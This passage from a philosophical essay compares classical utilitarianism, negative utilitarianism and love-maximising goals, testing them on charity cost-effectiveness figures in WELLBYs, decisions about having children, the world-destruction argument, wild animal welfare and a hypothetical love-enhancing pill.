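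| What $1,000 pays for | Estimated WELLBYs | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy in Zimbabwe (Friendship Bench) | 49 | Randomised trials |
| Therapy in Uganda and Zambia (StrongMinds) | 40 | Randomised trials |
| Wider access to palliative care in India (Pallium India) | 16–108 | Rough calculation |
| Cash transfers in poorer countries (GiveDirectly) | 8 | Randomised trials |
| Visits to lonely people | No estimate | None |

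A classical utilitarian who accepts these figures should prefer therapy to cash, since it does five or six times as much good per dollar. If she defines happiness as pleasure rather than life satisfaction, she has to treat the WELLBY as a proxy, but she has no obvious reason to prefer cash instead.

Pain relief is harder to place. Pallium India hopes to extend palliative care to the state of Karnataka. Stewart and colleagues assume this would cost $1–2 million and reach 1.1–3.1 million people who would otherwise go without. They rely partly on Pallium's guess that it could bring the expansion forward by five to eight years. They estimate that relief improves a patient's well-being by 2.72 points, but count only two weeks of it. After further adjustments, they estimate a gain of 0.07 WELLBYs per patient.

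Treating one person through StrongMinds produces 1.80 WELLBYs, including benefits in later years and to the rest of her household. So treating one depressed person counts for as much as relieving about 26 dying people for two weeks each. A classical utilitarian can accept this because the benefits of therapy last much longer, and so can a negative utilitarian who multiplies intensity by duration.

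Under Vinding's principle, the dying patients come first if their pain is unbearable. In a reply to the philosopher Gustafsson, the Center for Reducing Suffering makes a similar argument that both kinds of utilitarian theory are less plausible if they let enough minor pains outweigh a century of torture. This dispute is about how to add up suffering, and people who share a goal can disagree about it.

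Giving severe pain extra weight could also change the ranking. At the bottom of the estimated range, pain relief does better than StrongMinds if each WELLBY it produces counts for more than 2.5 ordinary ones, while at the top it does better without any extra weight.

The facts are also uncertain, because there is little good data on how pain affects satisfaction with life. The researchers therefore converted pain scores into well-being scores. One method gives an estimate of 0.13 points of well-being lost per point of pain, and another gives 1.09. They used the average, 0.61. With the lower figure, each patient's benefit would be about a fifth as large, and with the higher figure, 1.8 times as large. Pain scales may also bunch the worst pains together near the top, in which case the benefit is larger than estimated.

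The WELLBY also poses a problem for negative utilitarians because it doesn't distinguish reducing suffering from increasing happiness. A rise from 3 to 4 counts the same as a rise from 8 to 9. Plant and colleagues doubt that giving priority to the unhappy would change their ranking, because the most cost-effective charities already mostly help unhappy people. That is persuasive when comparing those charities with a rowing club in London, but it doesn't help a donor choose between helping depressed people and helping people dying in pain.

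A loving person who knows none of these people can use the same figures, since she wants them all to do well. She might still give cash a higher rank than it has in the table if she thinks poor families should decide for themselves what they need.

Someone who wants the most love will be more interested in the visits, but she has little evidence to go on. None of the 24 evaluations covers a charity that mainly works against loneliness. *Loneliness interventions across the life Rapid Review*, written for the British government's culture department (DCMS), reports persistent gaps in knowledge about which programmes work, for whom and at what cost. *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions Addressing Loneliness Among Adults* notes at the outset that many programmes reduce loneliness but that their value for money remains unclear.

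If a visiting scheme made a lonely person half a point more satisfied for a year, it would have to cost about $12 or less per person to match StrongMinds. In Britain that wouldn't pay a visitor for an hour, so the scheme would have to depend on volunteers. But someone who wants the most love needs to know how many relationships each dollar creates, how deep they are and how long they last. WELLBYs don't measure that, and neither do any of these evaluations.

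A donor's choice of charity often matters more than which of these goals they have. In 2023, the charity Guide Dogs spent about £74 million and formed 469 new partnerships between dogs and blind people. Plant and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $40,767 per WELLBY, over 1,600 times the figure for StrongMinds. A donor would have to care enormously more about the dogs' owners than about depressed Ugandans to prefer Guide Dogs. A donor who also counted the love between owner and dog would still be paying about £158,000 per pair, and could probably find a cheaper way to create love.

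So people disagree about the budget mainly because the facts are uncertain and because they differ on how to weigh short, severe pain against longer, milder misery. The goal makes a large difference only for someone who wants the greatest amount of love or compassion.

### Having a child

Suppose a child would have 60 units of happiness and 20 of suffering over her life, and would not affect anyone else. Having her raises happiness minus suffering by 40, so a classical utilitarian couple should have her. It also raises total suffering by 20, so a negative utilitarian couple should not. But if being childless would cause the couple 30 units of suffering, having her would reduce total suffering by 10.

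The couple might be able to adopt or have a new child, but not both. If adopting would give an existing child 20 more units of happiness and 10 fewer of suffering, it would improve H − S by only 30, so a classical utilitarian would still prefer to have a new child. A negative utilitarian would adopt. So would many people guided by love or compassion, because the child in the orphanage already needs parents.

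Classical utilitarians also have to decide at what level a life becomes worth living. Suppose a girl will rate her life at 6 out of 10 for eighty years. If the neutral level is 5, her life adds 80 WELLBYs. If it is 0, her life adds 480, and if it is 7, her life subtracts 80. Researchers can't find the neutral level just by asking her how satisfied she is.

In *Negative Utilitarianism and Buddhist Intuition*, Contestabile (2014) shows that advice about having children can depend on whether the scale used has negative numbers. Hospitals often use a scale on which even constant pain has a positive score. If parents used it to decide whether to have children, every new life would count as worth living, however painful. On a scale with negative numbers, they should avoid having a child who would suffer terribly. Contestabile also describes *negative preference utilitarianism*, which gives no value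 to satisfied desires and counts frustrated ones as bad. On that view, even an almost perfect life is worse than none, because it contains some frustration.

People guided by love have a different problem. They can't want a child to be happy for her own sake before she exists. But if they learn that any child they have will live briefly and in agony, they have a strong reason not to have one. It is hard to explain why her suffering would count against having her while her happiness wouldn't count in favour, since she would exist to experience either.

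The philosophical version of this puzzle is whether existing can benefit anyone. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's merely possible persons*, start from the claim that creating an ecstatic person makes the world better and creating a miserable one makes it worse. This would be easy to justify if existing could be better or worse for someone than never existing. But then it seems that things would have to be better or worse for her even in a world where she never exists. They argue that Ingmar Persson's defence of this idea fails. A classical utilitarian can avoid the puzzle by saying that happiness makes the *world* better, even if it doesn't make the child better off than she would have been. Someone guided by love can't easily give this answer, because she cares about people rather than total happiness.

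Maximising love gives a simpler answer. If the child and her two parents, sister and four grandparents all love one another, her birth adds fourteen loving relationships, seven from her and seven towards her. Her pain would not count against these unless the couple, like McTaggart, also counted other goods and evils.

The gap becomes very large for decisions about the distant future. A classical utilitarian may think it very important that huge numbers of happy people come to exist. Knutsson (2024) rejects the common view that securing such populations matters most. Better forecasts wouldn't end this disagreement, because it comes from the goal itself.

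### A world without anyone in it

Negative utilitarianism apparently implies that someone who could painlessly kill every sentient being on Earth ought to do it, because nobody would suffer afterwards. Critics often take this to show that the theory is false. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the objection in 1955 against his own view that some evils are too bad for any good to make up for. R. N. Smart presented it in English in 1958.

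In *The world destruction argument*, Simon Knutsson (2019) replies that classical utilitarianism has the same problem. Suppose someone could kill everyone and either leave the Earth empty or replace us with a larger and happier population:

| Option | H | S | H − S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and replace them | 300 | 90 | 210 |

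A negative utilitarian has to kill everyone, and a classical utilitarian has to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings. Knutsson finds the second more objectionable. He points out that killing seems easiest to excuse when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal. Killing to make room for happier beings seems much harder to excuse.

The comparison is fair as to motives, but the motive would make little difference to the victims. The injured animal may have only pain ahead of it, while most of the people killed under either plan would have wanted to go on living.

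The usual defence is that killing everyone would never have the best results in practice. Knutsson lists reasons for a negative utilitarian to doubt that it would be best. Sentient life could evolve again, surviving humans might learn to help wild animals, and people with different values usually achieve more by cooperating than by fighting. But he also lists opposing reasons, and doubts that anyone has shown that either theory is less likely than the other to recommend killing everyone.

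A utilitarian can add that good people should have characters that would never let them consider such a thing. But as with Clara's loyalty to Ruth, this doesn't change what the theory implies about the act. Knutsson's argument therefore successfully defends negative utilitarianism against classical utilitarians, but gives people who reject both theories no reason to change their minds.

The same problem arises for other goals. Someone who wants to maximise love has to approve of replacing humanity with beings who would love one another more. Knutsson makes a related point about a theory that values beauty as well as well-being, so counting more kinds of goods doesn't remove the problem.

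Even if an empty world would be better, it doesn't follow that anyone may bring it about. A compassionate person might wish that nothing capable of suffering had ever evolved and still refuse to hurt any creature.

Contestabile connects that wish with Buddhism. He argues that universal compassion fits the view that one person's happiness can't make up for another's suffering. He also considers the hypothesis that suffering has grown faster than happiness during evolution. Longer-lived animals with richer emotions have more to lose, and people with more complex desires find them harder to satisfy. Surveys in which most people say they are satisfied don't refute this, he says, because they leave out people who are dying or caught up in wars and accidents.

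He also appeals to caution. If an impartial observer knows nothing about the odds of different lives, it may be rational for her to avoid the worst possible outcome, and never existing is better than a life of torment. But because this rule considers only the worst case, it would favour an empty world over one with a billion excellent lives and a tiny chance of a single terrible one, which is a serious drawback.

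Some traditions go further and regard non-existence as perfect rather than as the lesser evil. Buddhists describe *nirvana*, the end of desire and of the sense of self, as an immense liberation, and people can apparently experience something like it in meditation. Contestabile explains that one needs a further belief to conclude that a world without anyone would also be perfect, such as the Hindu idea that beings return to a perfect, impersonal reality. Early Buddhists avoided such speculation. Without that belief, the conclusion seems doubtful, because a person who feels liberated in meditation still exists.

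A classical utilitarian has to estimate whether happiness exceeds suffering, and experts can disagree widely even about familiar animals. Knutsson reports how an agricultural economist and an animal welfare expert rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. Their ratings were close for caged hens (−8 and −7) but far apart for chickens raised for meat (3 and −8). A thousand of those chickens would add 3,000 to the total by one expert's rating and subtract 8,000 by the other's.

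Knutsson himself doubts that anyone's well-being is ever positive. He says that by calling a visit to a spa pleasant, he would mean only that it involved less discomfort than usual. If he is right, H is always zero, and classical and negative utilitarians agree about everything. The man who smells jasmine over a garden wall is as much of a problem for this view as for Schopenhauer's. Knutsson accepts that other people describe their experiences differently and isn't sure how to settle the matter.

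In *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, Ajantaival (2021) assumes that only suffering matters in itself. He focuses less on imaginary choices than on what this assumption implies for people as they are now. On this view, people should respect one another's freedom, because people suffer when others control them and the powerful often abuse control. They should protect friendships and communities, since lonely or embittered people suffer and may make others suffer. They should also rest and enjoy themselves enough to avoid burning out.

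Ajantaival does not regard these values as second-rate. If friendship prevents a great deal of suffering, a negative utilitarian has strong reason to protect it. This is a good answer to anyone who expects negative utilitarians to be dangerous to the people around them. It is less convincing if you think killing people is wrong even when it would reduce suffering, because Ajantaival's reasons depend on what actually reduces suffering.

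Another response is to change the goal. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, replaces hedonistic negative utilitarianism with a version based on needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Such a theory could, for example, count a person's need to go on living, which a theory that counts only suffering leaves out.

Negative utilitarians and people who want the most love disagree about the empty world because they have different goals. Classical utilitarians, who share a goal, can also disagree about the empty world if they hold different beliefs about the facts.

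### Helping wild animals

Many animals have far more young than can survive. Suppose a frog has 2,000 tadpoles, of which two grow up. If each survivor's life is worth 20 units and each of the other short, painful lives is worth −0.1, the total is about −160. If the tadpoles that die feel nothing, the total is +40. People with the same goal can therefore disagree about whether a pond full of frogs is good, because they disagree about what tadpoles feel.

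The effects of helping are also hard to predict. Contestabile quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who argues that animals multiply in times of plenty until starvation returns. Suppose each deer has 6 units of happiness and the parasite causes it 5 units of suffering. Treatment lets the herd grow from 100 to 140, and hunger then causes each deer 4 units of suffering. With contraceptives, the herd stays at 100 and each deer suffers only 1 unit.

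| Plan | Deer | H | S | H − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 600 | 500 | 100 |
| Treat the parasite | 140 | 840 | 560 | 280 |
| Treat it and give contraceptives | 100 | 600 | 100 | 500 |

Classical and negative utilitarians both choose to treat the sick deer and give them contraceptives. If the rangers can't afford the contraceptives, a classical utilitarian treats the deer anyway, and a negative utilitarian leaves them ill. A compassionate ranger may find it very hard to leave them ill, because she can see the sick deer but not the hungry ones that would be born if she treated them.

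Someone who wanted to maximise love, and thought that a doe loves her fawn, would prefer treatment *without* contraceptives, since more deer means more does with fawns. A ranger with goodwill towards every animal would have reason to cure a parasite, but that goodwill wouldn't settle what to do about a wolf and the deer it needs to eat.

Ajantaival thinks there are no simple answers here, even on a purely suffering-focused view. Peaceful societies depend on stable ecosystems, so he wants people with different values to agree on how to help the animals in those ecosystems. He also worries about spreading wild animals to other planets, where their suffering could multiply.

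For now, most of the disagreement about wild animals comes from disputed facts about what they feel and how populations respond. The goals give different advice when helping the animals changes how many of them there will be. Charity evaluations offer little guidance, because wild animals can't answer surveys about life satisfaction.

### A pill for affection

The philosophers Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu take seriously the idea that some couples could use drugs that might strengthen love, alongside counselling. Suppose a pill would make a bored husband and wife much fonder of each other, with no side effects. A classical utilitarian would recommend it if they and their children would be happier. A negative utilitarian would recommend it if their boredom makes them miserable or they keep quarrelling, but she has no reason to improve a marriage that is merely dull.

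Someone who wants the most love would recommend the pill to nearly everyone, including a woman whose husband hits her. If it makes her love him more and keeps her in the house, L may rise while she suffers. A friend who loved her would want her to leave him, and might even welcome a drug that made her love him less. In her case, the two readings of "maximise love" give opposite advice.

The readings also differ over consent. Secretly putting the pill in the husband's coffee could add as much love as giving it to him openly, but a loving wife would tell him, since he may not want to feel something just because she arranged it.

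The pill might not produce what VanderWeele calls contributory love. If the husband feels warmly towards his wife but still forgets that she is having an operation on Tuesday, the pill has given him little contributory love. If he starts to listen to her and goes with her to the hospital, it seems unfair to dismiss his love because a chemical helped. Few people would say a mother's enjoyment of her daughter's company was fake because antidepressants helped her feel it.

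Researchers would have to compare how people treated each other after taking the pill or a placebo, as with compassion training. For most couples, the advice depends on what that comparison shows. But for the woman with the violent husband, the goals would conflict even if we knew exactly what the pill does.

### Everyday choices and choices about who will exist

Most decisions affect people who will exist whatever we choose. For these people, less suffering usually comes with more happiness. Someone who recovers from depression through therapy feels less miserable, enjoys more and may have more patience with her children. Classical and negative utilitarians would both approve of the therapy, and a loving person would normally want it too.

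A new life contains both happiness and suffering, so maximising happiness and minimising suffering can lead to opposite choices about whether to create it, even when everyone agrees how the life will go. Compassion and goodwill give less definite guidance here because they are usually directed at somebody who exists or will exist.

Saving a life lies somewhere between these cases. The Royal National Lifeboat Institution, a British charity that rescues people at sea, reported saving 269 lives in 2023. Plant and colleagues credit each rescue with an average of 177 WELLBYs over the rest of the person's life. A classical utilitarian can count those years as a benefit, but a negative utilitarian counts only the suffering in them and any suffering the person prevents in others. She can still justify sending the lifeboat because it spares a drowning sailor terror and his family grief, and because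 people would be afraid if they couldn't count on rescue. The sailor's friends would want him back alive even if he had no family and had already lost consciousness.
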